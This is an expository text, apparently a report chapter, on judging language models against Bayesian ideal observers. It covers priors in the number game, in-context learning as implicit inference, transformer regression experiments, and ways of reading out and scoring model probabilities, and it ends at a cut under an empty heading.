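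People don't always do this, however. When one point lay inside the rectangle and one outside, only students who had first played the teacher tended to put the inside point in a corner. Shafto and colleagues suggest that practice at teaching may have affected how these students learned. An observer that assumes everyone interprets examples skillfully would overestimate people.

Helpful examples also tend to come in groups. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) examines how people teach regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, by giving strings that match and strings that don't. It reports that the helpful examples formed clusters, so they were not independent and their order mattered. For instance, a user might give a matching string and then change one character to show what breaks the match. Multiplying the likelihoods of such examples as if they were independent draws miscounts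 the evidence. If the four powers of two were worth only two independent draws, the odds over "even numbers" would be 69 rather than 4,800.

#### Words as well as examples

The same reasoning applies to instructions. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, studied how a listener works out which object a speaker means by a single word. Their model, the first version of what became known as the rational speech act model, assumes that speakers choose words in proportion to how specific they are:

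P(word | object) ∝ 1 / number of objects the word fits

A speaker says "blue" to refer to one of three objects: a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. The speaker chooses among the words that fit the object, weighting each word by one over the number of objects it fits. If the speaker means the blue square, "blue" and "square" each fit two objects, so the chance of "blue" is 1/2. If the speaker means the blue circle, "circle" fits only that object, so the chance of "blue" is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1), or 1/3. If all three objects are equally likely to come up, the listener should give the blue square a probability of 60 percent. A listener who went only by the meaning of the word would give it 50 percent.

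Some objects were more likely to come up than others, so Frank and Goodman measured the prior. They told a separate group of people that a speaker had used an unknown word for one of the objects, and asked them to bet on which one. These bets barely correlated with the bets of listeners who had heard a real word (r = 0.19), but multiplying them by the likelihood predicted the listeners' bets almost perfectly (r = 0.99). Some of the predictions were easy because some objects plainly don't fit the word. Without the predictions of 0 and 100 percent, the correlation was 0.87, which is still high for a model that took its prior from other people.

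### Equal weights and short descriptions

When all hypotheses get equal prior weight, the result depends on what a researcher counts as one hypothesis. If all 5,083 hypotheses in the number game had the same prior, the 33 rules together would start with less than 1 percent of the probability, because there are so many intervals. After the single example 16, the rules would have about 2 percent. Under Tenenbaum's prior they have roughly 70 percent, which better matches people's sense that 8 goes with 16. Outside a designed test such as AmbiBench, equal weights are a guess about users, and splitting one task into ten variants changes that guess.

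A second approach gives more probability to tasks with shorter descriptions. In a typical version, each extra binary digit in the description halves the prior. The same idea works for computer programs ranked by length. This approach gives "powers of two except 32" a lower prior than "powers of two" without anyone having to declare it unnatural, because the exception makes the description longer. A grammar that builds rules at random has a similar effect, since it produces short rules more often than long ones.

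A description's length depends on the language it is written in, as the exclusive "or" showed for grammars with and without "iff". Users also may not want a task that is short to describe. Murphy gives the example of the numbers 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400. If they come from an arithmetic rule, 400 seems likely to belong and 1183 doesn't, but the judgments reverse if they are healthy cholesterol levels. The numbers are the same in both cases, so no measure of their simplicity can supply the background knowledge behind these judgments.

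### Fitting the prior to people

A researcher can instead choose the prior that best predicts human judgments. Tenenbaum did this on a small scale by adjusting λ and the typical interval length. He also took the two families of hypotheses from earlier data on how similar people find different digits. The model with the 91 percent fit is therefore partly a description of people.

Ellis applied the idea to hypotheses in plain English. Given the example numbers, OpenAI's Codex, a language model of the time, proposed concepts in words and then translated each concept into a short program to determine which numbers belong. Ellis weighed the proposals using Bayes' rule and compared two priors over the sentences. One was the probability that a small language model assigned to the wording. The other represented each sentence as 384 numbers and used a learned weight for each number, so that the final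 predictions matched the ratings of Tenenbaum's eight participants.

In the number game, the prior based on wording fitted people's answers fairly well, and the tuned prior fitted them very closely. The gap was wider for the "wudsy" rules about coloured shapes, where tuning was critical. A logical rule can be worded in many ways, and the untuned prior depended more on the wording than on the meaning. With the tuned prior, the system explained 81 percent of the variation in people's answers and came within 3 percent of their accuracy. GPT-4 on its own did worse on both measures.

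The number-game result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ellis held out one test number at a time. The system predicted each rating after learning from the same eight people's ratings of other numbers, given the same examples. A stronger test used new participants and two new concepts: shapes with the most common colour and shapes with the least common colour. The prior tuned on the older concepts correctly predicted that people would learn both within a few rounds. A conventional grammar with 28 hand-picked primitives could not express either concept.

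The language models in this work are now several generations old, and later models have played the number game themselves. The method is still useful because it shows how to infer a prior from behaviour without asking anyone to state their beliefs.

### What the classic model misses

Lake and colleagues tested the number game more stringently with the hybrid model they published in August 2026. They used a larger set of human answers, covering 255 sets of example numbers, and held out 51 of those sets for the final comparison. They trained the network in the same two stages as for the coloured shapes. After the first stage it matched the Bayesian model almost exactly (r = 0.997), so the later changes come from the human answers used in the second.

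They also refitted the Bayesian model, first the prior alone and then both the prior and the likelihood. The last column gives the log probability each model assigned to the held-out answers. Values closer to zero are better.

| Model | Correlation with people | Typical error | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic Bayesian model | 0.66 | 0.302 | −31,333 |
| Same, with the prior refitted | 0.67 | 0.301 | −31,419 |
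| Same, with prior and likelihood refitted | 0.78 | 0.166 | −28,737 |
| Hybrid network | 0.81 | 0.153 | −28,158 |

With a correlation of 0.66, the classic model explains about 44 percent of the variation, less than half of what it explained in 1999. Much of the drop probably comes from the choice of examples. Tenenbaum's sets pointed clearly to a rule or a range, while many sets in the larger collection, such as 66 and 78, point clearly to neither.

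The second row is surprising. Lake and colleagues gave all 5,084 hypotheses in their version of the model whatever prior best fitted people, and the predictions for new sets hardly changed, so reweighting the hypotheses won't fix what the classic model gets wrong about people. Fitting the likelihood as well as the prior gave about four fifths of the hybrid's improvement.

This doesn't prove that people reject the size principle. The refitted likelihood had more than half a million adjustable values and could let a number partly belong to a concept, so it could change the hypotheses themselves. A simpler change, softening the whole posterior, made little difference.

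Given the numbers 66 and 78, the Bayesian model puts 53 percent on "multiples of 6" and 5 percent on "even numbers". The size principle explains the difference, since there are 16 multiples of 6 and 50 even numbers. But people mostly overlooked the multiples of 6 or found them unconvincing. The hybrid's predictions correspond to 46 percent on "even numbers" and some weight on "ending in 6", which the Bayesian model excludes because 78 doesn't end in 6.

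For 8, 80 and 48, the Bayesian model puts 89 percent of its weight on "multiples of 8", while the hybrid spreads its weight over multiples of 8, numbers ending in 8 and even numbers. People accepted numbers ending in 8, but also all the numbers in the 80s, which neither model predicted. Together these are the numbers that contain the digit 8, a rule that fits all three examples but is missing from the classic list. If it had the same prior as "multiples of 8", its posterior probability would be about a quarter as high. Some of the apparent human error may therefore come from leaving this rule off the list.

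Across Lake and colleagues' experiments, training on people's answers shifted the networks towards simpler concepts. In the number game, even numbers, odd numbers and last digits gained influence, while powers and multiples lost it. For the coloured shapes, the best-fitting rules used on average 2.2 fewer operations, even though the original grammar already favoured short rules. The shift also depended on whose answers the network learned from: in another sorting task, training on younger adults' answers raised the share of cases best described by a single-feature rule from 2 to 17 percent, but training on older adults' answers raised it only to 5 percent.

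The better fit makes the hybrid a better model of people, but not necessarily a better ideal observer. People may favour "even numbers" because they expect others to have it in mind more often than "multiples of 6", which would be a reason to change the prior. They may also fail to notice that 66 and 78 are both divisible by 6. An ideal observer should not copy that failure unless the users who set the task share it and so rarely think of multiples of 6. Fitting a model to people's guesses does not separate these two explanations.

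### Counting what users mean

For a baseline about real users, the prior should be how often they mean each task. This is hard to count because request logs record only what users typed, and the text of an ambiguous request doesn't settle which task the user meant. Follow-up messages such as "no, I meant the other column" help, but users who got what they wanted, or gave up, may not send one. An easier substitute is Frank and Goodman's method of asking a separate group to bet on what the speaker means before hearing the informative word, though this measures what people expect speakers to mean rather than what speakers do mean.

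The count also has to come from the right setting, as the cholesterol example suggests. Rare tasks need a lot of data. A hundred requests whose meaning is known can estimate a 60 percent share to within about ten points, but they would most likely include no request for a task that one user in a thousand wants.

How much an error in the prior matters depends on how users choose examples. Suppose the prior underrates "powers of two" relative to "even numbers" by a factor of ten. If users draw examples at random from the concept, slightly more than one extra example makes up for the error. If they choose examples without regard to the concept, no number of powers of two will correct it.

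## Tests where the correct prior is known

Nobody can easily count how often real users mean each task, but a researcher who trains a model from scratch can choose how often each task occurs. The researcher generates sequences of examples from a list of tasks at the chosen frequencies, then trains a small transformer (the type of neural network behind most current language models) to predict the next item in each sequence. Those frequencies are the prior, so the ideal prediction can be determined objectively.

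A model minimizes its average training loss by predicting as the ideal observer would, as an example from Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, shows. They trained one transformer on tosses of coins that land heads either 20 or 80 percent of the time, with both kinds equally common. They trained another on coins whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. In the first training set, 16 of every 17 sequences that start with three heads and a tail come from the 80 percent coin, so heads follows 76 percent of the time. In the second set, heads follows the same opening 67 percent of the time. A model can give only one prediction for this opening, and its average loss is lowest when that prediction equals the frequency with which heads follows, which is the posterior predictive probability.

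Feder and Urbanke measure loss in bits. A model that gave probability p to the outcome that came next loses −log₂ p bits. On tosses of the 20 and 80 percent coins, the first transformer lost 2.293 fewer bits than the second over 256 predictions. The difference between the two matching ideal observers was 2.290 bits, so the narrower prior helped the transformer almost exactly as much as it helped the ideal observer.

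### In-context learning as implicit inference

The idea that ordinary language models do something similar comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. A short biography typically goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out from the opening what kind of document it is reading. The same ability helps it complete the prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was". Xie and colleagues use the word "concept" for the hidden property that the examples share. On their account, the model answers by averaging over concepts, each weighted by its posterior probability, although it was not trained to learn from examples.

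Their proof assumes that each training document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process in which an unseen state changes from word to word and determines which words are likely. It also assumes that the language model has learned the distribution of training documents exactly, and that the concept behind the prompt is among those in the training data. Finally, each example must supply more evidence about the concept than is lost at the unnatural joins between examples. The joins are unnatural because real biographies seldom go from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Under these assumptions, the model's error approaches the lowest possible level as the number of examples grows without limit.

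Xie and colleagues tested this on an artificial language with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. When they trained the model on a single concept, or tested it on concepts absent from training, it failed to learn from the examples.

The assumption of a perfect fit also mattered. In one comparison, a 16-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, predicted held-out documents about equally well, with losses of 1.33 and 1.35. Yet the transformer answered 85 percent of the prompts correctly and the LSTM 96 percent. Prompts are rare sequences in the training distribution, so a model can depart from the ideal on them while barely increasing its training loss.

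### Two ideal predictors for one problem

The proof concerns the limit of infinitely many examples, but users give only a few. Linear regression lets a researcher calculate the ideal prediction after any number of examples. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) defined a task as a list of eight weights. Each example has eight random inputs and one output, which is the weighted sum of the inputs plus noise with variance 0.25. They drew a fixed number of tasks from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and used only those tasks throughout training.

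This set-up has two reasonable priors, and they lead to different ideal observers. The calculations are easiest to follow with one weight instead of eight. A task is then a slope w, and each output is y = wx + noise, where the noise has variance σ².

If the prior contains only the tasks seen in training, the ideal observer averages their slopes, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better:

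estimated slope = Σ wᵢLᵢ / Σ Lᵢ, where Lᵢ = exp(−(sum of squared errors of slope wᵢ) / 2σ²)

If the prior is the whole Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior density of w is proportional to exp(−Σ(y − wx)² / 2σ² − w²/2). This is again a bell curve, so its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives

estimated slope = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

Statisticians call this ridge regression. The σ² in the denominator pulls the estimate towards zero, the mean of the prior. If the prior has a different variance, the term becomes the noise variance divided by the prior variance. Noisier data therefore strengthen the pull and a broader prior weakens it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes.

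Suppose training contained only the slopes 1 and −1, and a user now shows examples with x = 1 whose outputs average 0.5.

| Examples seen | Estimate if only slopes 1 and −1 are possible | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

The observers in both columns are ideal for their own priors. If the user's slope is 0.5, the observer in the middle column becomes certain of a wrong answer because its hypothesis space contains no better one.

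### From remembered tasks to new ones

When Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on up to about 64 tasks, the transformers matched the ideal observer for those tasks. They did well on the training tasks but much worse than ridge regression on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, the transformers behaved more like ridge regression, and with 32,768 training tasks they solved new tasks equally well.

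In succeeding on new tasks, the transformer departed from the training prior. The ideal observer for the seen tasks still had a lower loss than the transformer on those tasks, but it did much worse on new ones. Raventós and colleagues tested whether this was just because the transformer could not store thousands of tasks precisely. They blurred each seen task in the observer's prior into a small bell curve and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred observer.

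Raventós and colleagues also varied the amount of training. More sequences per task made the model more like the observer that knows only the seen tasks when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and more like ridge regression when it was above. They interpreted this as a sharp transition between two algorithms.

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024) repeated the experiment in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* and tracked the models during training. With 128 to 2,048 tasks, the models first matched ridge regression on new tasks and then partly lost this ability. Testing such a model halfway through training would therefore have led a researcher to infer a different prior than testing it at the end.

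All these comparisons use predictions, which can be the same for two different posteriors if their averages are equal. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) therefore recovered the prior itself. They gave the transformer random inputs, let it generate the outputs starting with no examples, and fitted weights to each long sequence. Repeating this many times gives a sample from the model's prior over tasks. For a model trained on eight tasks, the fitted weights clustered near those eight rather than spreading over the Gaussian. This is stronger evidence than matching predictions if the order of the generated examples carries no information, which is hard to verify for a trained network.

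### A weighted mix of two predictors

Why would a model learn ridge regression when remembering the training tasks gives a lower loss? *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* explains it as a trade-off between loss and complexity. It treats the transformer's output as a mix of the two ideal predictions:

output = q × (prediction from the seen tasks) + (1 − q) × (prediction from the full distribution)

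The weight q depends on how long training has lasted:

log(q / (1 − q)) = γ × N^(1−α) × (loss saved by remembering the tasks) − (extra complexity of remembering them)

N is the number of training steps. The researchers estimate complexity by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. Ridge regression is one short formula however many tasks there are, while the other predictor has to store every task. If the loss term is 3 and the complexity term is 5, the log odds are −2, and the predictor that stores the tasks gets 12 percent of the weight. Once further training raises the loss term to 7, that predictor's weight rises to 88 percent.

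This explains why some models learned ridge regression and then forgot it. Early in training, models use ridge regression because it is simpler. Later, the lower loss from memorizing the training tasks outweighs that simplicity. More training tasks delay the change because a longer list takes more room to store, and because the tasks cover the space more densely, so memorizing them reduces the loss by less. The delay grows faster than the number of tasks, and may become so long that nobody trains for long enough to see the change.

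On this account, the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found could be a very slow transition. In a simpler problem, where the model estimates an urn's contents from a series of draws, the researchers saw the model drift slowly towards the tasks it had seen, even when there were many of them.

The equation has three adjustable numbers, α, γ and an exponent β inside the complexity term, which the researchers fit to a subset of the training conditions. In linear regression, the mix explained an average of 97 percent of the variation in the transformers' outputs. Part of this fit is to be expected, since either ideal predictor alone does well over much of the range. The match in timing is more telling, as the calculated weight q correlated at 0.98 or better with a separate measure of which predictor the transformer resembled more.

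The complexity term is the weakest part because a compressed file only roughly indicates how hard an algorithm is for a transformer to learn. The fit also covers only prompts from the training tasks.

The two groups use "Bayesian" differently. Raventós and colleagues call the ridge-like behaviour non-Bayesian because it is not optimal for the tasks the model saw. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* points out that this behaviour is optimal for the distribution those tasks came from, and that learning it can be rational for a learner that favours simple solutions. Both descriptions fit the measurements. A researcher who can choose the prior after seeing the behaviour can make many learners look ideal, but the second description is still persuasive because it accounts for many training runs with three numbers.

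### Which errors a better model can remove

For squared error, the split into a Bayes gap and a posterior variance in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* is a sum:

expected squared error = average of (model's prediction − ideal prediction)² + average posterior variance

Under the Gaussian prior, given one example with x = 1 and y = 0.5, the ideal estimate of the slope is 0.40 and the posterior variance is σ² / (Σx² + σ²) = 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20. If a model answers 0.50 for a new case with x = 1, its expected squared error against the noiseless true value is 0.20 + (0.50 − 0.40)² = 0.21. The two terms add because the ideal estimate is the posterior mean, so the true value's deviations from it average to zero.

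A better model can remove at most 0.01 of the total of 0.21. Only more examples can reduce the rest, which falls to 0.059 after four examples with x = 1 and to 0.015 after sixteen. Someone who saw only the total might spend a great deal on a larger model when three more examples from the user would reduce it more.

According to the paper's theory, the Bayes gap shrinks as the number of training prompts and their length grow together. In its experiments, a formula that used both explained 91 percent of the variation in the gap, while formulas that used only one of them explained at most 3 percent. The posterior variance includes uncertainty about which family of functions the user has in mind, for example linear or curved. Under the paper's assumptions, this uncertainty falls exponentially with the number of examples. After a few examples, the transformer came close to a reference that was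 given the family.

The split holds on average over tasks from the specified prior. On a single task, a model can beat the ideal observer by luck. For example, the model that answers 0.50 would do so if the slope were exactly 0.5. Feder and Urbanke therefore allow for negative gaps when they fix some of a source's settings instead of drawing them from the prior.

How small the gap gets also depends on how well the structure is hidden. In one of their tests, each of 16 symbols stands for a pair of values that change independently, and each sequence uses a new code to link symbols to pairs. The table gives the extra loss per prediction after 1,024 symbols, compared with a known-answer oracle.

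| Predictor | Extra loss in bits |
|---|---|
| Ideal observer that knows pairs exist | 0.038 |
| Eight-layer transformers | 0.040 |
| Ideal observer that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers | 0.134 and 0.143 |

The two-layer models did slightly worse than an observer that ignores the pairs, so they had probably made little use of them. The eight-layer models had clearly found the pairs, but they also had four times as much training data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from size.

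### Prompts from outside the training mix

A model might match the ideal observer on familiar prompts but differ from it on others. Feder and Urbanke tested this with a transformer that had learned a fixed code for pairs of independent values. They shuffled the symbols so that the code no longer applied, and gave the model no indication of the change. An ideal observer with the old prior still assumes two independent values, so it incurs an extra loss that persists however long the sequence is. In the harder version of the test, the theoretical value of this loss was 2.237 bits. The measured values on the test sequences were 2.299 bits for the ideal observer and 2.309 for the transformer. The ideal observer thus predicted the size of the transformer's failure, which is stronger evidence that the two behave alike than a shared success would be.

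The same held when the source changed partway through a sequence. The transformer adjusted as slowly as an ideal observer that assumes sources never change. Llama 3.2 adjusted much faster to the series of numbers, which would make sense if its training text often changed direction, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

The match does not hold in other cases. Panwar and colleagues first found that their transformers had no preferences beyond those in the training data. When given few examples, a model trained on a mixture of wave-like functions favoured slow waves if those were more common in training, and fast waves if the researchers made those more common.

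However, Panwar and colleagues found clear departures for families of functions absent from training. Each family in this test used ten of the 55 squares and pairwise products that ten inputs can form, and training covered between 10 and 5,000 of the roughly 29 billion possible families. An ideal observer for the training mix gives every other family a probability of zero. Transformers trained on few families did poorly on new ones, but those trained on the most families did as well on new families as on old ones, though their performance on the old ones dropped somewhat. They had generalized to something like "any ten of these products", the rule the researchers had used to create the families. An exact ideal observer would have required too much computation here, so Panwar and colleagues used a transformer trained on all the families as a stand-in, which makes the direction of the departure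 clearer than its size.

*Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* (Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) reports two further departures in small experiments. One is that the transformers were less likely than Bayesian inference to settle on a single component of the training mix when a prompt came from outside that mix. The two-slope case shows why this can help. After sixteen examples, the ideal observer is certain that the slope is 1, while a learner that kept a quarter of its weight on −1 would answer 0.5, which is correct.

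The second departure occurs when every component of the mix gives the prompt zero probability, as with the user who wanted only animals outdoors, so the posterior is undefined. The transformers could still produce sensible continuations by combining rules. Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no generalized form of Bayesian inference from the training data alone can explain this.

Training does little to determine how a model treats prompts it almost never sees, so behaviour there also depends on the network and how it learned. When Aswadi and colleagues gave regression examples from a new task to a transformer, the posterior they recovered matched neither the one for the seen tasks nor the one for the full Gaussian. They could not tell whether the model had departed from both or their method fails on such prompts.

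### What carries over to a commercial model

Outside researchers don't know a commercial model's training mix. Raventós and colleagues point out that it isn't even clear how to divide a large body of text into tasks and count them. A list of the tasks would not be enough either, because the frequency of rare tasks also matters. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, found that training mixes in which extreme tasks are relatively common make it easier for a model to find the right task when conditions change, but the model generalizes less well when training data are scarce.

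A small transformer that falls short of the ideal observer on prompts from its own training mix has failed to learn the best prediction, but a commercial model with the same shortfall may have learned the best prediction for a different mix. Drawing the test functions from a known distribution, such as a Gaussian process, establishes the correct prior for the test but doesn't reveal the model's own prior.

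The split between Bayes gap and posterior variance carries over because it holds for any model once the researcher has specified the tasks and how often they occur. It shows how much of the error only more examples could remove. The regression experiments also give a reason to compute several ideal observers, since a model that looks irrational against one prior may closely match the ideal observer for another.

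One check doesn't require knowing the prior, because any ideal observer's current prediction must equal the average of its possible next predictions, weighted by the probability it assigns to each outcome. For example, after three heads and a tail, an observer that started out considering all coin biases equally likely predicts heads with probability 2/3. Its next prediction will be 5/7 if heads comes up and 4/7 if tails does, and 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 is again 2/3. If the average were different, the observer would expect its prediction to move in a known direction and should already have adjusted it.

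In *Are Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck et al. tested whether language models available by 2024 satisfy the martingale property. They found violations and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The property applies to data whose order carries no information, such as coin tosses. A model trained on text, where order nearly always matters, may assume that the order of the tosses matters too, so a violation could reflect either that wrong assumption or a failure to update correctly.

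## Reading out a model's beliefs and scoring the gap

To compare a model with an ideal observer, a researcher needs the model's probabilities. A small transformer that predicts coin tosses outputs them directly, but a commercial language model outputs text. Researchers can take the model's answer alone, read the probabilities of its tokens (the words or word pieces it predicts one at a time), ask it to state a probability, or ask the same question many times and count the answers. These read-outs often disagree, so the oracle gap, the distance between the model's probabilities and those of the Bayesian oracle, depends partly on which read-out the researcher chooses.

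### Answers and token probabilities

An answer alone shows which label a model gives the highest probability, but not what that probability is. Suppose the ideal observer gives Y a probability of 0.9, a cautious model gives it 0.6 and an overconfident model gives it 0.99. All three answer Y. The difference matters when one error is worse than the other. In the earlier museum example, missing an X is four times as bad as a false X, so X is the better answer whenever its probability is above 0.2. The ideal observer still answers Y, but the cautious model switches to X. If missing an X were twenty times as bad, the ideal observer would also switch to X, while the overconfident model would still answer Y.

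Token probabilities reveal such differences. The researcher labels the options A and B and reads the probability the model gives each letter at the point where the answer goes. Models can favour an option because of its place in the list. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks each question once per option, with each option in a different position each time, and combines the results so that this preference cancels out.

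Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had given to four sets of questions and measured each answer's token probabilities after different preceding text. The average was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. A low value after the bare question doesn't necessarily indicate low confidence in the answer, since the model could have begun its reply in many other ways.

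The context also changed which answers looked most certain. Kim and Kang measured how often a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one. This happened 70 percent of the time with the models' stated confidence. With token probabilities, it happened 57 percent of the time after the bare question and 76 percent after the original prompt. Which read-out looked better therefore depended on where the tokens were read.

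Answers with several tokens are harder to score because each token's probability depends on the ones before it. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimates that covering 300 airport codes this way takes 300 to 900 runs of the model per distribution. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) points out that multiplying the probabilities also penalizes long answers. All else being equal, "animals outdoors" would score lower than "animals" regardless of the examples.

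Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the token probabilities of the final answer reflect only one line of reasoning. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines such a model's answer distribution as an average over all the reasoning it could have produced, weighted by probability. If a model settles on the subject task in 70 percent of its attempts and the place task in the rest, and each time gives the matching label a probability of 0.99, its overall probability for the subject task's label is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. A single attempt would show either 0.99 or 0.01.

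The method isn't available for many commercial models. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Google provides probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, OpenAI provides none for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never provided any. The forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* suggests that some calls to GPT-5.1 do return token probabilities. A user in another thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.6 Flash.

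### Stated probabilities

Any chat model can state its confidence as a number, and a single prompt can cover many options. But stated numbers are coarse. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) describes earlier studies that found stated confidence is mostly between 80 and 100 percent and mostly a multiple of five. A model that starts at 100 percent can't report a higher number when further evidence strengthens its belief.

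Jhang asked models for five weighted estimates and averaged them. Across 15 set-ups, with models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, this reduced the share of answers at 0 or 100 percent by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. In most set-ups, however, the averaged estimates also moved less in response to new evidence, in one case by 13.7 points. The data specify only which direction a belief should move, so they can't show which format produces updates closer to the right size.

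We may also learn little from stated numbers about what the model would do with them. When Kim and Kang supplied answers for models to rate, the ratings barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 with both read-outs on the same 30 science questions. The coefficient that describes how the model transforms probabilities was about 1.06 from stated numbers and 0.80 from token probabilities. A researcher who had used only one read-out might have mistaken the result for a property of the model.

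### Repeated sampling

Counting a model's answers over many calls requires neither access to token probabilities nor a model that is good at stating numbers, but it fails when the model gives its best guess every time. An ideal observer that considers Y 90 percent likely, and all errors equally bad, would answer Y every time if called 200 times. Anyone inferring its belief from those counts would conclude that it was certain.

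Models also fail when explicitly asked for random draws. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls, but correctly gave 70 and 30 percent when asked to describe the distribution. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, 78 percent of the answers were 42.

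The collapse is already present in the token probabilities. On some of these tasks, the top answer was so far ahead that a 70/30 split would have needed a temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) of about 17, while the API allows at most 2. Jang and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions makes the problem worse. They measured the gap between a model's probabilities and the target by *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Across five tasks, the average distance for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B was 0.20 before such training and 0.54 after it.

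Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, found the same mismatch in a smaller Qwen model, which put a probability of 0.678 on heads for a coin that the prompt described as landing heads one time in 200. They also correct for chance, because even a perfect sampler from a 70/30 distribution would miss the target by an average of about 3 percentage points over 200 draws and about 8 points over 20 draws. A researcher should subtract that much before attributing the rest of the gap to the model.

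A stated distribution can be much more varied than a sampled one. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* reports that 300 requests for a single travel destination produced two airports, while one request for a distribution produced 35. More variety isn't necessarily more accurate, but *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared both methods with human data and found that most general-purpose models matched it more closely when they stated the distribution. Models trained specifically on human behaviour tended to do better when sampled. Sampling is also useful for reasoning models, because repeated attempts average over different lines of reasoning, provided that the answers vary.

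### Measuring the distance

The simplest score for these probabilities is the *accuracy gap*, the ideal observer's accuracy minus the model's accuracy on the same prompts. The gap is zero for both the cautious and the overconfident model, because both always choose the same label as the ideal observer.

*Log loss*, Feder and Urbanke's score of −log₂ of the probability given to the correct outcome, also takes confidence into account. The *excess log loss* is the model's loss minus the ideal observer's loss. Its average has a simple form. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the ideal observer's posterior predictive probability of label y, and q(y) the model's:

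average excess log loss = Σ p(y) × [−log₂ q(y)] − Σ p(y) × [−log₂ p(y)]

= Σ p(y) × log₂ (p(y) / q(y)) = KL(p ‖ q)

The last sum is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from the ideal to the model. The first line weights each label by p(y) because that is how often the label is correct after this prompt, if users' tasks come from the assumed prior. Averaging both sides over prompts shows that the expected excess log loss equals the expected divergence from the posterior predictive.

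The divergence is never negative, so no model can have a lower expected loss than the ideal observer when the assumptions hold. It can also be calculated for each prompt without the correct label, which removes the effect of lucky guesses. If the assumed prior is wrong, the divergence may no longer equal the difference in expected loss. It is still positive, but a model whose predictions better match what users want can have a lower loss than the ideal observer.

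For the cautious model, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4), or 0.33 bits. For the overconfident model, it is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.01), or 0.21 bits. The ideal observer's average loss is 0.47 bits, the lowest any model can achieve.

Swapping the two sets of probabilities gives KL(q ‖ p), which weights each label by the model's probability instead of the ideal observer's. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* treats p and q alike by averaging their divergences from the midpoint m = (p + q)/2: ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m). It is always between 0 and 1 bit. The table adds a third model that is even more confident.

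| Probabilities of Y and X | Accuracy gap | KL(ideal ‖ model) | KL(model ‖ ideal) | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 (ideal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The most confident model is the worst of the three by the first divergence, but it beats the cautious model by the other two. KL(ideal ‖ model) is large when the model gives almost no probability to a task that is still possible, while KL(model ‖ ideal) is large when the model leaves probability on a task that the evidence has ruled out. The first error is usually more serious in a model that helps users, because a task with almost no probability is hard to bring back when a later example supports it.

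That penalty becomes infinite when a model gives zero probability to something possible, which makes the score sensitive to rounding. If the ideal is 52 percent, a model that states 50 gets a penalty of about 0.001 bits, but if the ideal is 98 percent, a model that states 100 gets an infinite one. Researchers usually avoid this by replacing zeros with a small floor, but the score then depends heavily on the floor they choose. When the ideal is 90 percent and the model states 100, the penalty is 0.53 bits with a floor of one in a thousand and 1.52 bits with a floor of one in a million. Because models often state probabilities of 0 or 100 percent, a published divergence is hard to interpret without its floor.

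A gap can also arise because the model has less information than the reference. In one of Samanta and colleagues' tests, a model inferred which of four types of viewer had rated a series of films. The reference used the full distribution of ratings for each type, while the model received only the averages. Samanta and colleagues therefore treat the reference as an upper bound and expect even a model that reasons perfectly to fall somewhat short of it.

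### Coherence within and across conversations

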